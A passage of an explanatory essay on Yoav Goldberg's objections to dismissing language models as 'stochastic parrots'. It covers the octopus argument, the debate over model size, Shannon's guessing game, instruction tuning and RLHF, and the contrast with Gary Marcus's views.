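# Yoav Goldberg's criticism of dismissing language models as "stochastic parrots"

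## The "stochastic parrots" claim and Goldberg's 2021 criticism of it

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the risks of building ever larger language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The term compares a language model to a bird that repeats speech without knowing what the words mean, and "stochastic" means involving chance. It has since become a common way to dismiss the technology altogether.

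Yoav Goldberg, who works on natural language processing (the handling of human language by computer) at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objects to that dismissal. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) cites his study of whether a model makes English verbs agree with their subjects, as part of its review of what language models learn about grammar. Goldberg endorsed most of the parrot paper in January 2021, in the same piece that criticised it. In 2023 he granted that the models do not really understand language, but he disputes how much follows from that.

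### How a language model works

A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. Each piece is a token: a word or part of one. After "Open the", a model might give "door" a probability of 0.3, "window" 0.2 and "sincerely" almost nothing. Multiplying such probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

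Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given".

The oldest language models count word sequences. A bigram model estimates from a collection of texts how often one word follows another, such as "window" after "the", and a trigram model uses the previous two words. In her lecture slides *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) traces these models to Claude Shannon in 1948 and prefers the term "corpus model", since the probabilities describe a particular collection of text.

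Neural models replace the counts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the program predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. To generate text, it draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. For decades engineers used language models mainly to rank candidates, for instance to choose the more plausible of two transcriptions of a recording, and Bender describes text generation as the same machinery turned inside out.

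By 2021 the leading design for language models was the Transformer, a network that can process long stretches of text at once. Bender and colleagues tabulate how fast these models grew. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. Switch-C, in 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes.

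### The argument behind the metaphor

A year before the "stochastic parrots" paper, Bender and Koller argued that such a program cannot understand language. They separate form from meaning. Form is the observable text, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, that match each expression e with a communicative intent i, the thing a speaker wants to achieve by using it. Understanding e means recovering i. They also define a relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and their standing meanings s, which stay constant wherever people use the expression. A speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent, and the listener infers the intent using what they know about the speaker and the situation.

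"Open the window!" works because speaker and listener share a world with a window in it. Grounding is the link between a word and something outside the text, such as an object, an action or an intention. A language model's training text contains only expressions, not the intents behind them or their standing meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that the text therefore holds too little information for any program, however large, to learn how expressions relate to either.

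Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it satisfies A by sending praise, as B did in reply to similar messages. Then an angry bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and O has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

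They also argue that A accepted O's catapult reply because she assumed a person had written it and supplied the meaning herself.

In 2023 Bender offered a version of the octopus thought experiment that puts the reader in the octopus's place. She asks whether you could learn Thai if you had unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but someone had removed every document with pictures or with text in another script. You might look for an illustrated encyclopedia or a translation of a book you know well, but either would help only by bringing in information from outside the Thai text. Children do not learn a language from exposure alone either. Bender cites studies in which television or radio alone failed to teach a language, and others in which children learned words faster when child and carer attended to the same thing and both knew they were doing so.

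The octopus story contains both a prediction about behaviour and a thesis about understanding. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect its words to the world. Chatbots now routinely give sensible answers to questions like A's. This counts against the prediction but does not quite refute it, because chatbots are not trained only to predict text. Developers also train them on human judgments of their answers. The thesis about understanding does not depend on how well chatbots answer. If understanding is the recovery of a communicative intent, and intents come only through contact with a shared world, then good answers alone cannot establish it, though whether to accept that definition is a philosophical choice.

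### What the parrot paper claims

Bender and colleagues adopted this argument and applied it to social harm. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that the output still seems meaningful because people interpret any text by imagining who wrote it and what that writer takes for granted, and cannot easily stop doing so when there is no writer. They therefore describe coherence as "in the eye of the beholder".

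The authors see a danger in fluent text for which nobody is accountable. In one of their examples, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, Facebook's machine translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A garbled translation might have alerted the police to the error. The authors also anticipate the objection that engineers can give a model a purpose by steering it towards a chosen style or topic. They reply that steering is not intent, and they propose distinguishing the two by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

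Bender told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us*, that the phrase is meant to "make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, said in 2026 that the phrase applies to the language model, not to the larger AI systems that companies now build around one. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly argues that next-token prediction is only one stage of training, and that the phrase dates from a time when later stages were in early development. Goldberg also later came to hold that chat models are more than language models.

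The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the definition, goes through it line by line and finds some lines harder to defend than others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" includes the claim that training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", but Salvaggio points out that much of the internet consists of people doing just that. He defends the line by arguing that the data preserve the surface of these exchanges but not the intent behind them. He finds it hardest to defend the claim that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well by a measure learned from people's preferences, and Salvaggio sees this as an industry adjusting text to an imagined reader.

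Arguments about the phrase also get confused because people mean different things by it. Some mean that a model is just a bigger table of which words follow which. That describes a trigram model but not a Transformer, whose internal representations let it handle sentences that no table of counts could cover. Others mean that a model's apparent reasoning will fail on unfamiliar problems. Experiments can test that claim, and the results have gone against it as models have improved. Still others mean that a model cannot revise what it has learned once training ends, that it has no aims of its own, that it is not conscious, or that it cannot be held accountable for what it produces. Better test scores would settle few of these claims. The 2021 definition itself combines several meanings. "Haphazardly stitching" suggests the table of counts, "without any reference to meaning" is about grounding,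 and the passages on accountability concern the social role of a speaker. A critic can therefore lose the argument about one meaning and switch to another without anyone noticing.

### Goldberg's first objection: size

Goldberg's 2021 piece disputes none of this. The parrot paper was famous before its publication because Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over it. On 23 January 2021, after the final version came out, Goldberg posted *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* on the code-sharing site GitHub. He called the paper important, urged people to read it and said he agreed with most of it. He accepted the "stochastic parrots" description without argument and extended it to smaller models, writing that they "are also stochastic parrots".

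Goldberg objected to the subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" He sorted the paper's worries into three: the energy that training consumes, training data too vast for anyone to know what is in it, and models that repeat the faults in that data. He argued that none of these depends on model size. Switch-C had the most parameters of any model in the paper's table, yet it used computing power more efficiently than some smaller ones. Other designs reuse the same parameters in several layers, which lowers the parameter count without lowering energy use. A small model trained on bad text will be just as racist or sexist as a large one, and no easier to interpret. He feared that people who heard that large models were dangerous would conclude that small ones were safe.

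Gebru replied on social media that "size" in the paper includes the size of the training data. The first sentence of the introduction does measure size by both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In an update the next day, Goldberg called this an odd use of the word and said the argument still failed under that definition. He accepted that a lot of data does not guarantee diversity or quality, but said the paper gives no reason to think that data can be too big. He asked why a very large amount of good text, if someone managed to collect it, would be worse than a small amount.

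Goldberg overlooked Bender and colleagues' answer to the question of when a dataset is too big. They say it is too big when its makers can no longer document what is in it. They recommend setting aside a budget for documentation and collecting only as much text as it will cover, and Bender's slides give this same answer under the heading "How big is too big?" Goldberg could fairly reply that this limit depends on money and effort and would rise with the budget, but that is a different complaint from saying that the question has no answer.

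A commenter on Goldberg's piece argued that larger models are harder to interpret. Even a simple linear model becomes hard to understand with a billion parameters, but if a model with a hundred parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could work out what it does by brute force. Large models also need expensive hardware, which discourages outsiders from studying them. Goldberg did not reply in the thread. The comment refutes his claim that size is irrelevant in principle, but it has less force for the models in dispute, because even BERT, about five hundred times smaller than GPT-3, was far too large to inspect by brute force.

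The paper also contains two links to size that neither of them discussed. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers extracted personal information from a language model's training data, and larger models gave up such information more readily than smaller ones. The other link runs through fluency. A trigram model is a stochastic parrot by the paper's definition, yet hardly anyone would take a page of its output for a person's writing. The harms that depend on readers being misled grew as models became fluent, and in 2021 fluency came with scale. (That connection has loosened since, as developers have learned to make fairly small models that write well.)

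So Goldberg is wrong that none of the paper's concerns are about size, though he is right to warn against trusting small models. The best evidence for his warning is a finding the paper cites as an example of bias, that BERT, one of the smaller models in the table, links phrases about disabled people with negative words.

### Goldberg's second objection: politics

Goldberg's other objection was to the paper's section 6.2, on risks and harms. He read it as prescribing that a language model should not repeat the dominant world view in its training data, produce slurs, or use phrases such as "both genders" or "woman doctors" as often as the data do. He said he shared many of these views, but he called them "north-american and left-leaning" opinions and faulted the authors for never acknowledging that a reasonable person might instead want a model that reflects how people actually use language.

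His best example is a toxicity filter, a program that flags abusive messages. A filter built on a language model whose vocabulary and training text contain no slurs will let very toxic messages through because it can't recognise them. Scholars who study political speech also need the offensive parts of the record, and a program that writes fiction in the style of Charles Bukowski will need some misogyny. Where a slur would do harm, Goldberg would rather block it in the application that uses the model than remove it from the model itself.

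Several readers answered that he was attacking a position the authors do not hold. The commenter who had raised interpretability pointed to the conditional wording of section 6.2, which says that if a model outputs abusive language, certain harms may follow. On that reading, the section lists risks for a careful user to weigh. Goldberg allowed for this reading in his update, though it had not seemed natural to him, and said that anyone who read the section that way probably agreed with him on everything except the charge of one-sidedness.

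Other parts of the paper support Goldberg's critics. In section 4.1, Bender and colleagues object to a widely used dataset whose makers threw out every web page containing any of about 400 "bad words". They write that this also removes the places where gay and transgender people talk among themselves, including text that reclaims slurs. This objection, which appears two sections before the passage Goldberg criticised, is close to his own point about crude filtering. They also address the politics of such choices in section 4.3, where they write that building a definition of a contested matter, such as sexual harassment, into an algorithm is "necessarily political", and that any such definition will match some people's views and clash with others'.

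Another commenter objected to the demand for a disclaimer, arguing that most research on language models rests on an unstated belief that bigger is better, yet nobody calls those papers one-sided. Requiring only dissenters to state their assumptions, the commenter argued, makes them look less trustworthy than the majority. This is a good point about fairness between authors, but it does not address Goldberg's substantive question of whether it can be legitimate to build a model that keeps the biases of its source.

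Goldberg had a case on that question, which the paper leaves out. He later said that historians and sociologists had told him they would like a model of a body of text with all its prejudices intact. These users want a model that parrots. The essay *mapping latent spaces* supports him from the perspective of the historical disciplines. Historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and genres, which had no single author with a clear purpose, so a machine that recombines the forms of its training text does not trouble them.

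Goldberg's sharpest critic, a commenter writing as MadamePratolungo, accused him in March 2021 of confusing data with the world. He had contrasted "the data as it is" with "the world as we believe it should be", and she thought this treated text scraped from the internet as a neutral picture of reality. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" shows at length that such text is skewed. GPT-2's training data, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, and 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men.

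Goldberg answered on 8 April that he had chosen both words on purpose. He argued that Reddit text shows only how people write on Reddit, and that one may reasonably want a model of exactly that. He agreed that many applications must protect minorities, but doubted that the language model was the right place to do it. He conceded that a model probably does not accurately reflect the language in the text it is trained on, because models tend to exaggerate what is common and understate what is rare, and researchers had found them amplifying the biases in their data. He called this a fault that needed fixing.

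This brief concession limits Goldberg's argument. He had presented a choice between a model that mirrors its data and one that improves on them, and he now agreed that the first kind did not yet exist. A historian who used a 2021 model to study the prejudices of a past community would have seen them magnified. Bender and colleagues had warned of this amplification in the section he criticised. It is still coherent to want a faithful model, as Goldberg did, but that principle was no defence of the models that companies were then releasing.

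MadamePratolungo wrote again nine days later. She said nobody denies that an anthropologist studying Reddit would want a model of Reddit, but that problems arise when a general text generator learns from the same sources. Her example was GPT-3 associating Muslims with terrorism. She asked whether Goldberg opposed choosing and documenting training data carefully. He did not reply there, but he had more or less answered in January, when he called all of section 4, which contains that recommendation, an important read. A later commenter, Roman Werpachowski, added two concerns that neither of them had mentioned, that small, hand-picked datasets can miss small groups entirely and that the people who pick the data bring their own biases.

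## Goldberg's 2023 argument that the models deserve interest even without understanding

In the mid-2010s Goldberg did not expect much from bigger language models. When asked on an academic panel what he would do with unlimited computing power and no labour costs, he said he would train a huge language model "just to show that it doesn't solve everything". Goldberg (2023) recounts this answer self-critically in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, an essay he posted on GitHub in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In it he explains why he had come to find the models remarkable while still agreeing with much of what their critics said.

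Goldberg's undated lecture slides, *GPT-3 as a few-shot pattern recognizer*, contain part of this argument. He gave the model a few examples of a task, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, and let it continue the pattern. He called GPT-3 "great on form" and was even more impressed that it could pick up a task from so few examples. He also tested whether it could match a verb to its subject when other nouns stood between them. It did much better on sentences with relative clauses once he added two such examples. But he rated its understanding of language as "meh", and he headed a long run of slides "GPT3 as memorizer / GPT3 as interpolator".

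By January 2023 he thought his panel answer had been "sort of" wrong. ChatGPT could do everything he had in mind at the time of the panel, though it had not solved everything. In the slides he remembers the answer differently, saying the huge model was meant to show that size "doesn't solve language understanding". That claim is narrower and has held up less well. He placed the jump in ability somewhere between 60 billion and 175 billion parameters. He now credited size with much of the models' power, though two years earlier he had argued that their harms did not depend on it.

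### Shannon's guessing game

Around the time of the panel, Goldberg was giving a popular lecture with a seemingly opposite message, that a machine able to predict text perfectly would be as intelligent as a person. He built the lecture on a game from Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and supplied the right letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right, or 69 per cent. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In "oblong", for instance, the guesser missed the first three letters and got the last three.

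Shannon used the guessing game to measure English itself. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries only about one bit per letter once a reader has up to 100 letters of context. Someone who knows the language can predict the rest. Even a perfect player therefore makes mistakes, because writers make real choices. Perfect play means giving each possible continuation its true probability.

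Goldberg used the game to show how much a player needs to know. Some guesses depend on word endings, others on grammar, meaning or how people talk to one another. The hidden text could be anything people write, such as a conversation, a description of an experience or a piece of advanced mathematics. He argued that a player must understand the text, imagine the situation and respond as a person would to continue every such text well. He called the game "AI-complete", meaning that a program that mastered it would have solved every other problem in AI. He acknowledged that people sometimes need to ask about images and other things that a text-only player cannot perceive.

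The scoring rule used in training can reward this kind of knowledge. A model's loss on each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text begins "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". A model that matches the verb with the nearest noun, "cabinet", will give too much probability to "is". If it gives "are" a probability of 0.5, its loss is 1 bit. A model that has learned to match the verb with "keys" might give "are" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of only about 0.07 bits.

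The same rule rewards factual knowledge. After "The capital of Australia is", the grammar allows any city. A model whose training text mostly mentioned Sydney might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of about 2.3 bits, while one that has learned the fact might give it 0.9, for a loss of about 0.15 bits. Nobody has to program in the grammar or the geography, because the adjustments that reduce the loss improve the model's predictions on both.

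However, training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so if one token in a thousand depends on facts like this one, learning them all lowers the average by only about 0.002 bits. Two models with almost the same average loss can therefore differ in which facts they have learned.

### Perfect play and human play

Goldberg's argument concerns a perfect player. It doesn't show how close a real program will come, or which abilities an imperfect one will lack. He could give the lecture and the panel answer in the same years because he believed both that perfect prediction required intelligence and that the neural networks of the time would get nowhere near it.

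In the lecture he also made a stronger claim, that even playing "at human level" would require human-like intelligence. He told his audiences that people are great at the game without practice and that computers are bad at it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directly, using 18,530 guesses by 60 people at the next token in random passages from the web. The players were right 29 per cent of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same material. A model with 125 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

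Part of the gap arises because many tokens are fragments that only an engineer would recognise. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, they showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models, but anyone who is bad at stating probabilities scores worse under this method, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

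Even with these caveats, the results weaken the "human level" version of Goldberg's argument, since nobody would call the intelligence of a 125-million-parameter model human-like. Shlegeris and colleagues explain the mismatch by the difference between predicting text and writing it. A predictor must weigh all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one good one, and the predictor also gains from details that hardly affect whether a text makes sense.

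Goldberg could fix the claim by saying he meant every possible text, not an average over web pages. People still did better than the models on some special material, such as a collection of mathematics problems. A program that matched people on every text, including hard proofs and answers to unusual questions, would need a great deal of human ability. But the revised claim is close to true by definition, since it amounts to the claim that a program able to write whatever an intelligent person could write is intelligent, at least in writing.

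OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a related argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and he wants AI developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of average prediction loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures he released on how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. It reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. This is better evidence for the lecture's basic intuition than Goldberg had at the time, although developers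 changed much else about their models over the same years.

### Why ChatGPT is more than a text predictor

Goldberg distinguishes ChatGPT from GPT-3. As far as he knew, GPT-3 had learned only from text that people had written for their own purposes, which is what researchers had long meant by language modelling. He accepts the core of Bender and Koller's argument for such a model, which has the word "blue" but can't connect it to a colour. He argues that ChatGPT escapes this limit, at least partly, because its developers added instruction tuning, training on computer code, and RLHF. He calls his explanation "hand-wavy" and hopes to make it more formal some day.

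Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good answers written by people. An annotator might write "please summarize this text", paste in an article and add a summary. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but "summarize" now appears repeatedly at the start of texts that include a summary. Goldberg thinks this gives the word some grounding in the human concept of a summary. It also helps the model learn what users want when they ask for one. He expects the objection that the web already contains many such pairs, and answers that direct instruction is easier to learn from, just as it is easier to learn what a dog is by being shown one and told "this is a dog" than by overhearing people talk about dogs.

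A reader named dcorney accepted that a model could ground words for operations on text, such as "summarise", "translate" and "paraphrase", but asked whether the same method could ever ground "floor", "chair" or "dog". This is a good distinction, because a summary is itself a text, so the training data can include actual summaries as well as the word, but it can't include actual chairs.

Goldberg makes a similar argument from code. Programmers write comments in ordinary language that explain what their code does, so a file may contain the comment "sort the names alphabetically" followed by the instructions that sort them. Goldberg sees the comment and the code as two separate systems, one describing an intention and the other carrying it out, and calls this an explicit pairing of form with meaning. He also guessed that newer models learned from programs paired with their outputs, which he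 considered a stronger kind of grounding. One commenter replied that his own paper, published a year earlier, had used that method.

Another commenter objected that code is only more language. A programming language is simpler than English but still a system of symbols, and the grounding critics ask for is a link to something outside language. Sensors or robots might supply some of it. Goldberg answered the comments on grounding together on 13 January. He believed that the models' grounding was partial, but said he had no way to assess how much was grounded. He added that he did not find grounding very interesting, because he had never tried to build human-level AI, and a great deal is possible without it.

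That reply concedes most of the objection. Neither code nor a program's output contains a physical object such as a chair. But the output depends on what the computer did when it ran the program, so a model that predicts outputs correctly has learned something about how programs behave as well as how they look. Whether this counts as meaning depends on whether one accepts Bender and Koller's requirement that meaning connect language to something outside it. Goldberg's lack of interest also seems inconsistent with his own essay, where grounding is the main reason he gives for treating ChatGPT differently from GPT-3.

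His account of RLHF mistakenly describes learning from demonstrations, which usually comes before RLHF. In his description, a model observes a conversation between two people, one playing the user and the other the AI, and learns to respond as the second one does. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, developers usually train the model on demonstrations first. The model then produces answers, people say which ones they prefer, and the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. In an example from a Stanford (2026) lecture, one answer scores 8.0 and another 1.2, and training makes answers like the first more likely. Three months after the January essay, Goldberg (2023) distinguished the two methods correctly in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

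The correction slightly helps his case. A demonstration is one more text to imitate, but a preference carries information about what a person wanted, which is close to what Bender and Koller mean by intent. That information is limited, however, because the model learns only that one answer scored higher than another, and the reward model's scores may not match people's preferences.

Goldberg thought RLHF was the least interesting of the three additions, but reinforcement learning has since become much more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic that prediction loss does not depend on this later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same prediction loss, but Lorica reports capability scores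 of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, uses Kaplan's figures to show that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. These figures support Goldberg's claim that prediction alone does not account for what the models can do. They don't support his ranking, though reinforcement learning on problems and code goes well beyond the human feedback he was writing about.

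In a 2026 blog post, Margaret Mitchell distinguishes a language model from the AI systems built around it. She describes a model as parroting short spans of text that are likely to come next, and she defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a guard against taking fluent language for a sign of intelligence. Goldberg, by contrast, holds that further training changes the model itself, so an instruction-tuned network is already more than a language model, even with no other software attached. Both would deny that a current chatbot product is simply a stochastic parrot, but they would probably disagree about the network inside it.

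### Arguments that are true but "boring"

The best-known part of the essay lists common complaints about the models that Goldberg considers mostly true but irrelevant to his purposes. He answers the complaint that the models don't really understand language with "Sure. They don't. So what?" He gives much the same answer to the claim that they never will, and adds that he is happy with approximate understanding. When people say that the models don't understand language as humans do, he replies that the models are not humans and can still reveal a lot about how language is structured.

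Goldberg answers each of these complaints by granting that the models do not understand but denying that this makes them not worth studying or using. The critics' conclusion follows only if understanding is necessary for something to deserve such interest, and few people would accept that premise once it was stated. People value calculators, for example, even though calculators do not understand arithmetic. *Against LLM Reductionism* takes the same approach to the claim that a model is "just" autocomplete. It accepts that the comparison is partly true but rejects the suggestion that the models merely memorise, citing evidence that they can learn general algorithms.

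Goldberg responds differently to the claim that nothing meaningful can be learned from form alone. He disputes that it applies to ChatGPT, which he says did not learn from form alone. This reply therefore depends on his arguments about instructions and code.

When critics say that a model only connects pieces it has seen before statistically, Goldberg answers that it is magnificent how far statistics can go. He asks readers to consider how many terrible ways there are to combine words and phrases by statistics, and how many of them the models avoid. His reply has force because "statistics" covers Transformers as well as word counts, so calling a system statistical does not by itself imply any limit on what it can do. Shannon credited human speakers with "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", in which he included grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treat a related mistake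 as common and call it the "String Statistics Strawman".

"So what?" is a better reply to someone who wants to close the subject than to someone who is asking another question. The list also covers the cost of training and running the models, their biases, their unknown effects on society and their failure to cite sources. Goldberg calls cost an economic question. One commenter pointed out that he had mainly considered training, while companies run their models continuously, and that cheaper computing tends to increase demand. A government deciding whether to approve a data centre needs to know about energy use, whether or not the models are interesting. In his reply on 13 January, Goldberg agreed that the topics were not boring for everyone. He said some of them interested him too, but as questions about particular uses or the ethics of deployment, not about how well the models handle language.

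The commenter pisabell2 rejected that division. He said that asking ChatGPT about good restaurants in Drummondville, a town in Quebec, would produce a list of places that had never existed there. He argued that a language model learns which statements are well formed but not which are true, and does not know that it lacks this knowledge. Goldberg replied that he had touched on this in his own list of limits. Pisabell2 was astonished that an essay could put so little weight on truth. His complaint applies to language understanding as well as to deployment, because telling whether a speaker is asserting something or inventing it is part of understanding what they say.

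Another reader suggested that some of the limits Goldberg took seriously, such as the models' poor handling of time, follow from the lack of understanding that he had called boring. Goldberg's wording supports this, since he says those limits keep the models from "fully understanding" language in some real sense. He seems to object to the bare statement that a model does not understand, because it gives a researcher nothing to do. He seems more interested when someone says what the model gets wrong, because researchers can work on that.

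### The same reply about agents

By 2025 people had begun to dismiss AI agents in a similar way. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by running commands and passing the results back to the model. Bruenig (2026) states the sceptical view clearly in *What even is an autonomous AI agent?*, which criticises the mystical way people talk about agents. He built a small coding agent to show that a language model only receives text and sends text back, and that the surrounding software does the rest, such as controlling a computer or doing someone's shopping.

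On 14 June 2025 Goldberg (2025) responded on the social network Bluesky to comments that agents are "just software around LLMs" (large language models). He wrote that this is true by definition but misses the point. Software isn't magic, but it does take engineering, and engineers do not yet have good practices for building systems that contain language models. This is a better reply than "So what?" because it addresses the engineering problem that the dismissal leaves out. Bruenig's description could be entirely accurate without being enough to build an agent that works reliably.

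That November he returned to the skill that had impressed him in GPT-3, its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this "in-context learning". Goldberg said that it is a form of generalisation from examples and "very cool", but that it clearly is not learning, because the effect does not last. He asked readers to suggest a better name.

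## Where Goldberg differs from Gary Marcus and from generative linguists

Goldberg replies "So what?" to people who dismiss language models because the models do not understand. Gary Marcus and generative linguists make different arguments. Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur known for his scepticism about current AI, argues that the models' failures come from this lack of understanding, and that engineers will have to supply what is missing. Generative linguists follow Noam Chomsky in describing language by formal rules and attributing much of it to an inborn capacity. They mostly do not dispute that the models are useful, but they deny that the models explain human language. Goldberg, Marcus and the linguists set out their views separately, so this section compares published positions rather than reporting a debate.

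### What Marcus thinks is missing

Marcus and Elliot Murphy argue in their 2022 essay *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know* that the language models of the time lacked reference, cognitive models and compositionality.

Reference is the connection between words and the things they stand for. If a speaker says the cat is on the mat and means Felix, a listener who thinks of Furrball has misunderstood. Marcus and Murphy argued that even Siri, Apple's voice assistant, handled reference better than GPT-3. Siri responds to "play the next song" by changing the track, whereas GPT-3 could only continue the text.

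But they called Bender's claim that such models cannot have a semantics "perhaps slightly overstated", because a system trained only on sentences might in principle build a representation of the world and link sentences to it. Goldberg accepts the core of Bender's argument as it applies to models trained on text alone, so he is closer to her on this point than Marcus is.

The Siri example also supports Goldberg's position. If linking a request to an operation counts as reference, then an instruction-tuned model that summarises on request has some reference too, which is the partial grounding Goldberg claimed for ChatGPT. Agents built on language models now run commands on computers, so the essay's remark that the models do not connect to anything in the real world is out of date. Marcus and Murphy had allowed that a language model could be one component of a system that acts.

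By a "cognitive model", Marcus and Murphy mean a lasting representation of the things in some world and how they relate, which a listener updates as a story goes on. OpenAI had asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It answered that some experts believe the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Marcus and Murphy blamed the lack of any representation of experts, socks or digestion that could have exposed the answer as nonsense. Goldberg also counts the failure to separate knowledge from guesswork among the models' real limits, so he agrees with Marcus about the failure itself.

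Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole comes from its parts and how they are arranged. "The second blue ball" means the second of the blue balls, wherever it stands in the row. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions, and people can choose whether to read them literally. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus called compositionality his "touchstone for AI" and said it was mainly what he meant when he wrote that AI had hit a wall.

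Most of the 2022 essay's evidence on compositionality comes from image generators. When asked for a blue cube on top of a red one, DALL-E put the red cube on top about as often as the blue one. A picture shows how the system combined the words, but GPT-3 produced only text, so Marcus and Murphy conceded that any measure of what it understood was indirect.

### A test of simple sentences

Marcus and Murphy later helped test chatbots directly on comprehension. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions for *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, using common verbs and people's names. One question states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Half the questions mentioned three people and half five.

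The researchers asked seven chatbots each question six times, three times with no limit on the answer and three times with an instruction to use one word, which gave 240 replies per chatbot. They tested most of the chatbots in December 2023. They also tested 400 native speakers of English, each on half the questions.

As a group, the chatbots did no better than guessing. GPT-4 got 83 per cent right, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66 per cent each, and Bard did worse than chance. Falcon was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer all three times on only 83 per cent of the questions. People did much better. The researchers' statistical analysis implies that a typical person would get a typical question right about 96 per cent of the time when answers could be any length.

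Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models lack a "compositional operator", a mechanism that governs how grammar and meaning combine. The chatbots made mistakes on easy sentences, but the experiment does not identify the cause. All seven were neural language models, so a flaw they all share cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much better than Bard.

Those chatbots are now about three years old. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent in all nine categories of a difficult grammar test, including sentences in which the model must work out who "himself" or "herself" can refer to. The test covers grammatical form, so it does not directly replace the questions about who deceived whom, but the scores make it hard to believe that language models have a general inability to handle sentence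 structure.

Marcus and Goldberg draw different conclusions from language models' failures. Marcus and Murphy expected the field to reach a dead end unless engineers tied these models closely to reference and cognitive models, which they thought might take "another revolution". They still wanted large-scale learning in the system, partly because nobody can work out the meaning of an idiom from its parts. Goldberg treats specific failures as problems for researchers to work on and doesn't judge the whole approach by them.

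The improvement since 2022 favours Goldberg, at least on the failures Marcus chose as examples. Marcus could reply that developers achieved it partly by adding things he had asked for. For instance, he and Murphy complained that InstructGPT could not look anything up on the internet, which current chatbots can do. The disagreement is then partly about whether a language model with search, tools and further training is an improved version of the old approach or a different approach.

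### Whether behaviour shows knowledge

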